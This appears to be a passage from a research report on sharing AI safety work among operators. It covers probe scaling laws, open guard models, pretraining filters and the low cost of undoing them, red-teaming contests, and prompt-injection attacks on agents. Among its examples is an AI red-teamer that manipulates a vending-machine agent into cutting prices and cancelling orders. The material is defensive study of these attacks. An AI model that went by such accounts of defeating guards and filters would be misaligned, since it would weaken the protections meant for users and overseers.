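*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured how a probe's accuracy depends on the number of labels and the size of the model. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels each. To make the tasks difficult, they built their data from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair has a harmful request about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes and a harmless one about stage money.

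Their measure of error is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful example and a random harmless one in the wrong order. A perfect probe has an error of 0, and random guessing has an error of 0.5.

With very few labels, every probe performed little better than chance. As labels increased, the error fell quickly and then levelled off at a floor. Larger models had a lower floor and reached it with fewer labels. Wu and Wei summarise this pattern in two formulas:

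E(N) = A·N^(−α)

E(N,D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

N is the size of the model in billions of parameters, and D is the number of labels. E(N) is the floor, A is the floor for a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the floor falls as models grow. The second formula adds to the floor whatever remains of the gap between the floor and chance. B determines how many labels it takes to close that gap, and half of the gap is closed when D equals B/√N.

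For judging whether factual statements are true with the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models, the constants are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. A model with 7 billion parameters then has a floor of 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098, and its probe gets halfway to that floor with about 1,300 labels.

| Labels | Share of the distance to the floor that remains | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% | 0.32 |
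| 10,000 | 11% | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.103 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.098 |

Suppose 100 operators each have 1,000 labels. A classifier trained on one operator's labels has a predicted error of 0.32, and pooling all the labels reduces this to 0.103. If a label costs $1, each operator has spent $1,000, but reaching the same accuracy alone would cost it $100,000. If ten such groups then combine their labels, the predicted error falls only to 0.098.

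Ten operators who pool 10,000 labels get about four fifths of the improvement that a hundred operators would get, and the smaller group is easier to organise. Diminishing returns also limit a large host's advantage, since a probe trained on a million of its own labels would be barely more accurate than one trained on the small operators' pool.

### How far the formula can be trusted

These constants describe one task and one model family. Across the 70 measurements behind them, the typical gap between the formula and the measured error was 0.030 (root mean square), and the largest was 0.115. The typical gap is much larger than the predicted difference in error between training on 100,000 labels and a million. The formula also underestimates the number of labels needed in this example. It predicts that the 7-billion-parameter model reaches an error of 0.15 with about 8,600 labels, but the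 model needed about 16,000. It predicts an error of 0.10 with roughly 230,000 labels, but the model did not reach that with a million.

Wu and Wei found the same general pattern in all five model families and all six of their tasks, but with different constants. The number of labels that the 7-billion-parameter model needed varied enormously from one task to another:

| Task | Error of 0.20 | Error of 0.15 | Error of 0.10 |
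|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | 96 | 330 | 920 |
| Detecting harmful instructions hidden in documents | 250 | 1,600 | 8,200 |
| Judging content against a written policy | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| Judging factual statements | 6,200 | 16,000 | Not reached |
| Detecting harmful requests inside jailbreaks | 5,000 | 61,000 | Not reached |

An operator that wants to catch plainly worded harmful requests could label enough examples in a few days, so it has little need to pool examples with other operators. Pooling is more valuable for catching disguised requests and for judging requests against a detailed policy, which are also the cases where a good filter matters most.

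The constants above are for the probe design in Constitutional Classifiers++, which uses every layer and every token. A simpler probe, which uses one layer and only the last token of the prompt, learned faster. On the Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, it was the better choice on the factual task up to about 32,000 labels. A small operator working alone would do better with the simpler probe, so the worked example overstates the operator's disadvantage.

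Most of the measurements also come from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The predictions may therefore be somewhat pessimistic for models in normal use. On the factual task, the simple probe made 13% to 40% fewer errors on the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base versions.

The error measure covers all possible thresholds, but a production filter must use a very strict one to avoid blocking ordinary users. Wu and Wei therefore repeated part of the analysis, measuring the share of harmful examples that a probe misses when it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of harmless ones. The formulas fitted those results about as well.

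### What a pool of labels cannot fix

More labels can't reduce a probe's error below a minimum set by its model. By the same formula, that minimum is 0.059 for a model with 70 billion parameters, and a probe on that model reaches an error of 0.076 with only 10,000 labels. This is lower than a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model could reach with any number of labels. Most downloads of open models are of small ones, so many self-hosters will face this limit. They can avoid it by sending suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, but they then need a second machine or an outside service.

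The formula also assumes that all labels follow the same rules. A security company and a homework site may label the same request differently, so operators would have to agree on common definitions first, or restrict the pool to material they all want to block.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) took a probe trained on English prompts and tested it in nine other languages. Accuracy fell when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, and it fell further in languages with less text available for training AI models. This was partly because the models' internal activations separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in those languages. A probe trained on a pool of English labels may therefore protect speakers of less common languages poorly, and adjusting its threshold for each language would not fully solve the problem.

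### A new probe for each model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. When a developer releases a new model, someone normally has to train a new probe, choose a threshold and test the result, so frequent releases make this a recurring fixed cost. Labelled prompts may remain partly useful, because a harmful prompt is harmful whichever model receives it. Labels for full exchanges are harder to reuse because each model writes different answers.

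Closely related models may be an exception. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four open-weight base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, one that followed instructions and one that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. On the main set of test prompts, the probes' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results on a second, independent set were similar. Self-hosters often run such versions of a well-known model, so one probe could serve many of them.

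Those probes worked less well as filters, wrongly flagging between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, which suggests that they responded partly to alarming language. Even when a probe ranks prompts well, an old threshold may not suit a new model, so each operator would still have to check how often the probe raises false alarms.

Self-hosters can at least access the activations that a probe needs. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a small classifier that runs on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The classifier has 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the model, and needs no outside infrastructure. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful material caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 99% on one public test and 83% and 84% on two others. The researchers didn't test it on other models or against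 attackers trying to defeat it.

A developer that publishes a model could train a probe of this kind once and release it with the weights. Any self-hoster could then run it for almost nothing, although an abuser could leave it out. The developer would pay the whole fixed cost and collect no access fees from self-hosters to cover it.

Even a free probe leaves some work for each operator. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could let jailbreaks through, so every installation needs its own tests. Operators also need traffic to measure how often the safeguard blocks people. Anthropic ran its final system silently on live queries for a month to measure its 0.05% refusal rate. At that rate, a self-hoster with 1,000 queries a day would expect about 15 flagged queries in a month, too few to reliably distinguish a refusal rate of 0.05% from one of 0.07%.

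## Tests of safeguards that independent operators can reuse

A separate safety classifier, often called a guard model, can check text from any model, whereas a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. One developer can therefore build a guard model and publish it for thousands of operators to use. On familiar tests, the best published guard models come close to the performance of one large host's internal tool. They do much worse on complicated policies, new kinds of attack and less common languages.

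### A classifier that reads the operator's policy

gpt-oss-safeguard judges text against a written policy and gives its reasoning along with a verdict, as OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner does. The text may be a user's message, a model's answer or a whole conversation. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could supply a policy on cheating, or a review site one on fake reviews. The operator can read the reasoning to see where the policy was unclear. But the reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy, as OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

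OpenAI compared the two published models with Safety Reasoner and with GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model. The first test used a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the second used ToxicChat, a public set of users' queries to an open-source chatbot. OpenAI reported F1 scores for both. In the third test, the model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them.

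| Model | 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat | Several policies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |

The published models match the internal tool on the first test and trail it by less than about 2 percentage points on the second. The gap widens to between 6 and 9 points when several policies apply. The smaller model does nearly as well as the larger one, so operators with a single graphics processor lose little by using it.

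A large host may also be able to do better than Safety Reasoner. A dedicated classifier trained on many labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks. An operator that does this must again pay for labels, unless it can pool them with other operators.

### Policies with exceptions

Published guard models struggle a lot with the exceptions and conditions that real policies contain. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The next adds rules that depend on context, such as one that requires written consent only when the user asks about location data. The third expresses its rules through invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. For each conversation, the model must name exactly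 the rules that were broken, about six on average.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion), whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

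Requiring an exact match is harsh, because an operator that only wants to know whether to block an answer can tolerate a mistake about which of six rules the answer broke. Another limitation is that other AI models wrote the conversations and policies, although human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed. Even so, the guard model's score fell from 38.6% to 2.0%, a far steeper drop than GPT-5.5's.

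Most of that loss disappears when the guard model judges one rule at a time. This takes more computing, because a policy with exceptions has about 29 rules on average and each needs its own run. Someone must also work out beforehand which exceptions apply to which rules, as Zhang and colleagues did for the models they tested. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the social network Bluesky's policy in a similar way, running one open classifier ten times on every post, once for each type of harm. The free model can therefore handle a complicated policy, but the operator needs more computing and preparation than with a stronger model, which can do the same work in a single pass.

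Small guard models sometimes outperform large general ones. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 8 billion parameters that also reads user-written policies. It classified about 90% of one test set correctly, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 caught more of the unsafe material (94% against 82%) and outperformed the small guard on a second test set. An operator would need to test both on its own policy and traffic before choosing.

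### Attacks that the guards had not seen

Published test prompts may overstate how well a guard works, because its developers may have trained it on those prompts or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as ordinary business, research or security work. The table gives the results for six of the guards.

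| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught, all sources | Harmless prompts allowed, all sources | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
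| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that allows nearly everything therefore scores better on the public set. Estimates from Young's totals suggest that Llama Guard 3 caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was poor on both and didn't really get worse. By the same estimates, Qwen3Guard fell sharply, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

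Young says the older Granite Guardian generalised best, since its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it caught only half of all harmful prompts and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, a false alarm rate that few operators would accept.

The sample of new prompts is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and their author chose attack styles that seemed likely to work. Young can't establish whether Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training or had learned to recognise their blunt style. The study also left out commercial classifiers, whose terms of service restrict such tests. It provides good evidence that free guards miss disguised requests, but doesn't show how much better a large host's own classifiers would do.

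An operator can also lose protection by installing a guard badly. ShieldGemma's smaller version scored from 49% to 69% depending on which standard instructions Young placed around each prompt, while Qwen3Guard's score moved by only one point. Two of the ten guards answered a harmful request instead of labelling it, in 11% and 14% of their responses. Software that passes on a guard's output without checking its format could show such an answer to the user.

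Protection also depends on which guard an operator chooses. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested guards on 100 harmful exchanges in each of several categories. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Qwen3Guard at its strict setting caught all of them, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 97%, and Llama Guard 4 caught about 77%. All three are free to download, so choosing a weaker one reduces protection without saving any money on the licence.

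### Less common languages

PolyGuard, an open guard model, covers 17 languages according to its developers, and Alibaba reports 119 for Qwen3Guard. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), much of the multilingual training data consists of machine-translated English examples. These can teach a guard another language's vocabulary without teaching it the local slang or the threats that speakers actually make.

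*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a new open guard and compares it with older ones on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. Its F1 score was about 83%, against 78% for a Qwen3Guard model five times its size and about 66% for Llama Guard 3. The new guard's accuracy held up fairly well in European languages, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, but in Hindi it missed 22.2% of harmful answers, compared with 4.6% in English.

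Llama Guard 3 raises few false alarms in languages other than English but misses many harmful prompts. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that it caught 58% of harmful prompts in one multilingual collection and 29% in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught 72% and 45%, so paying for a large general model would have reduced the number of missed prompts but not eliminated them.

Smaller tests also found weaker results in languages with less training data. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared a guard from the Qwen family with human judges on 50 prompts per language and found 100% agreement in Korean but 70% in Swahili. With so few prompts, the exact gap is uncertain. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety policies in African languages, measured an F1 score of 97% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard in English and warns that such English scores are misleading about performance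 in other languages.

OpenAI's multilingual test of gpt-oss-safeguard used general exam questions in a chat rather than asking the model to classify text under a policy, so it didn't directly measure moderation. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% of questions correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba, which gives some reason to expect weaker moderation in Yoruba too.

### ROOST and the work around the classifier

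A classifier only labels text, so someone still has to connect related accounts, review borderline cases and decide whom to ban. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that gives away software for this work. A coalition of major technology companies and foundations launched it in Paris in February 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Opening the Gates to Online Safety* (2025), and ROOST reports initial funding of $28 million. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, Casey Newton contrasted this support from large platforms with the many safety jobs that platforms had cut since 2023.

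ROOST has two main tools. Osprey applies rules written by an operator's staff to activity as it happens, and Coop is a console where reviewers work through flagged material. Discord built Osprey and donated it, while ROOST acquired the technology behind Coop from Cove. Osprey fits Varian's best-shot case well because Discord had enough at stake to build the tool for itself, and others can now use it at little extra cost to Discord.

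ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. Discord built Osprey, so Bluesky and Matrix are more informative examples of reuse. Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* adds that Musubi offers a managed service based on Coop and that Zentropi has connected its own labelling software to Coop. There are also early signs of interest in gpt-oss-safeguard. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a 2026 hackathon on child safety where OpenAI helped engineers from other companies test and apply the model.

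These examples show that some companies will adopt free safety software. But Bluesky, Discord and Matrix are social and messaging services whose users were already complaining about abuse. A bank or hobbyist that runs a language model privately has less reason to install a review console. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* gives operators free source code to run on their own machines, but they still have to pay reviewers. A managed service such as Musubi's could spread some of the remaining work over many clients, though those clients would again depend on a central provider.

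Testing is another fixed cost that one organisation can pay on everyone's behalf. ROOST has launched an independent study of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material, and the study will produce a guide to evaluating them. The guide could help small operators choose a tool without repeating the comparisons themselves.

### Published, shared and optional

Anyone can download a published classifier, including people who want to defeat it. They can try as many prompts as they like on their own machines, where no host sees the failed attempts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studied attacks that make a classifier raise false alarms about harmless images, which a company could use to disrupt a competitor's service. The attacks worked 76% to 86% of the time when the attacker had the classifier's weights, but the same images worked on other classifiers less than 4% of the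 time.

The second figure suggests that operators gain something by using different guards, but it may not apply to every attack. The attacks failed to carry over because the guards in this study processed images with different components. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the risk of shared failure by the number of different attacks needed to compromise a whole group of models. A low number would mean that operators had gained little real diversity by choosing different products.

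Operators can keep part of a shared safeguard private. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't learn what policy an operator has written for it or what other checks the operator runs alongside it. This makes an attack harder to prepare, but each operator has to do some work itself.

A more basic weakness is that published classifiers are optional, and someone who self-hosts a model to misuse it won't run one. Protecting other people from that misuse requires a safeguard built into the model itself.

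### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer can remove text about a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it properly. The developer pays for this once, and every copy of the model has the protection without its operator installing anything. Anyone who wants to abuse the model has to make an effort to get around it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they removed text related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword search picked out suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The full filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $11,500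 at $4 per processor-hour. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

The protection also lasted longer than safeguards added after training. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the alternatives. This also helps honest self-hosters, many of whom train a model further on their own documents. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on unrelated text, the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the removed subject, while a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working.

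Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. In their experiments on models that predict the properties of proteins, recovering the filtered abilities cost less than $80 even for the largest model. These estimates assume that the person already has suitable data and the skill to use it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own, and that controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data may also be necessary.

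Larger models may be harder to restore. In the protein experiments, the cost rose steadily with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. This is an extrapolation, since their largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

Filtering out individual words and phrases, instead of whole documents, also becomes more effective with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the model was only as weak as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

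In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by actively suppressing medical knowledge throughout training. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 20 times as much further training to recover that knowledge as a model that relied on filtering alone. This was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the original training text. Suppression also weakened the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

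A published model imposes that loss on everyone, including legitimate researchers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a host can instead filter the model and let trusted users consult a restricted database. This works because a filtered model can still use information provided in its prompt. The same ability is a weakness in self-hosted models, since anyone who has the relevant documents can supply them, though they may gain less from the model because they could read the documents themselves. Some safeguards added after training helped against this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack.

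Filtering also suits only some kinds of misuse. A developer can try to remove specialised biology knowledge, but a convincing scam email requires little more than fluent writing, which every customer wants. For fraud and harassment, self-hosted models still depend on optional classifiers and on refusal training that a user can remove.

Even the measured resistance to further training may be less reliable than it appears. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the advantage of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model could disappear without any change in the released model's behavior. A developer can report which attacks a safeguard survived, but those results don't establish the minimum effort the next attacker will need.

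## Experiments on red teaming and how far its results carry over

Developers use red teaming to estimate how much effort an attack would take. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts against the final system, which combines a probe with a larger classifier, and found one high-risk flaw. A large host can spread the expense of such testing over all its traffic. Smaller operators can share the expense only if one operator's findings help the others.

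### What a finding costs

Outside testers competed for bounties, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. They looked for a single method of getting the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a flaw as high-risk if the method worked on at least six questions, giving answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

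| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Attempts per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 53,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 113,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 114,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 198,000 |

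Rarer flaws cost more to find because testers make more failed attempts before each success. Testers needed nearly four times as many attempts per flaw on the final system as on the earliest one.

*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, gives a rough price for this work: about $20,000 for 144 hours from seven experts, or $139 an hour. At that rate, 1,736 hours would cost about $241,000. In the earlier example, that comes to $24 per million queries for a host with 10 billion queries a year and $2,411 per million for an operator with 100 million. Anthropic may have paid much less, because bounties reward results rather than time. The person who found the flaw needed 30 hours, and many of the others may have been paid nothing.

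A small operator with a strong safeguard would get little assurance from spending $20,000 on red teaming, even if the testers found nothing. In the 144 hours that buys, testers working at the pace of Anthropic's would make about 16,400 attempts and have only an 8% chance of finding a flaw as rare as the one in the final system.

The ranking of the four systems is less certain than it looks in the table. Even if the final system were as weak as the earliest one, testers would have a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. The testers' skill matters too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, for the system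 with a small classifier followed by a larger one.

### Public competitions

Several developers can share the cost of recruiting testers through a public competition. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which people attack AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sponsor the contests together with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first of two large contests, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second.

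| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge, spring 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The prizes came to about $3 per success in the first contest and $5 in the second, not counting staff and computing. These successes were cheap partly because a contestant only needed to make one agent break one rule, whereas Anthropic's testers needed a method that worked on most of its questions about weapons.

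The second contest covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of flaws.

Contests have since become regular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection, which develops Beam, is also paying for a three-week bug bounty with other AI developers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's new contest for agents offers $300,000 in prizes.

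Operators can use some of the results for free. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models with attacks drawn from 19 contests and 8.5 million conversations. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a similar index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, while still answering harmless ones. These scores help an operator choose a model. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, so an operator can't simply run them on its own modified version.

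### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues chose 2,679 successful attacks from the contest and ran them on 15 models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These figures somewhat overstate how well attacks carry over between models, because the attacks run on each model included some first found on that model.

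*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) counts only attacks first found on models other than the target. These attacks succeeded in 2.7% of trials on a Claude Opus model, 7.3% on GPT-5.4 and 40.3% on a Gemini model. The rates are only loosely comparable because each model faced a different set of attacks, but both studies found that Opus resisted nearly all attacks found on other models, while weaker models often failed.

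How well an attack transfers also depends on which model it was found on. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the overlap. Still, the 2025 challenge showed the same pattern, as well as a tendency for models from the same developer to share weaknesses.

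The developer of a robust model therefore has findings that would help almost everyone else, but it learns little from attacks on weaker models. It so has little reason to trade findings, much as Gordon and colleagues' model of information sharing predicts.

The contest data is also shared in a way that favours large developers. Dziemian and colleagues give participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes get the full set. The public gets 95 attacks on Qwen, all of which failed on every closed model. Self-hosters of Qwen can use these to test their systems, but attackers can also use them against those systems. Outsiders can request an evaluation on the full set, which would be more useful to a self-hoster than the public sample.

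Attacks also go out of date. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reran human-written attacks from the late-2025 contest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and none worked. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-made versions of well-known published attacks, one of which had succeeded 98% of the time on an older model, failed in all 40 trials on newer models. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. A host can protect all its users from old attacks by moving them to a newer model, but a self-hoster that keeps its old weights stays exposed.

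### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some of the filters around them. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which human testers had persuaded OpenAI's models to break their standing instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts slightly better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI (2025) warns that this was to be expected, because the testers had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models and the Claude models might have different ones.

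Another test used 60 harmful questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored somewhat worse than o3, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. Anyone who borrows a test may therefore still have to pay people to check the results.

VentureBeat reports that separate tests by OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models trained to reason before answering generally resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. OpenAI found the exercise fairly easy to run but wanted more standard software for future rounds. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* has since reported on talks about this kind of testing.

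### What each deployment must test again

An agent's tools change both its weaknesses and the harm it can do. In the prompt-injection contest, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that called software tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The difference was larger for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. Only one kind of attack was among the most effective in all three settings.

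Anything an agent reads can contain hidden instructions, so the tests it needs depend on the operator's data. In the spring 2025 challenge, indirect attacks, which hide instructions in that data, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. An agent that opens email from strangers needs tests that an agent restricted to a company's own manuals may not need.

The evidence on system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, is mixed. *Domain-Conditioned Safety* found that newer models still resisted the old attacks with a minimal system prompt, which suggests that this resistance comes from the weights. But in OpenAI's tests, Opus 4 was better at keeping to explicit prohibitions, and Sonnet 4 at following strict formats. An operator that writes its own rules still has to check that the model follows them.

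Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on an operator's own examples, can invalidate safety test results that the developer paid for. O'Brien and colleagues found that it can undo a safeguard added after training. An operator that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat even the general safety tests.

An experiment at OpenAI's office shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. Researchers gave GPT-Red, an AI model trained to find attacks, a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. These attacks worked only because the agent could set prices and manage orders.

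### How much operators can share

Operators can reuse red-teaming work on the model itself, but work on what each operator has added is specific to that operator. The contests suggest that much of the work is reusable when operators use their models for similar tasks. Researchers saved 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge and tried them on 19 models. With 10 to 100 attempts per task, most models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke the rules on nearly every task.

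Attacks carry over less well from one task to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* finds that most attacks were closely tailored to one task and model. One exception was a template that worked on 33% to 58% of tasks, depending on the model, when researchers changed only the harmful request. In the later contest, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These are the most widely applicable attacks, so a typical attack would work on far fewer tasks.

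None of these figures shows how a testing budget divides between core and remainder, but the earlier prices can illustrate it. Suppose the core costs $241,000 and each operator needs $20,000 of local tests. If a hundred operators each pay for everything, they spend $26.1 million in total. If they share the core, they spend about $2.2 million, and local tests make up 89% of the total instead of 8%. A company that builds an agent on a hosted model must also test its own tools and instructions, so self-hosting doesn't cause all of this local spending.

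European rules let developers reuse some safety work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the EU's AI code of practice must arrange outside testing of their models for systemic risks, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

### Who gains from automated red teaming

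Automated red teaming uses one AI model to attack another. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that such methods could easily produce many attacks but tended to repeat known ones or invent new ones that failed. By July 2026 they had improved greatly. On a copy of the prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

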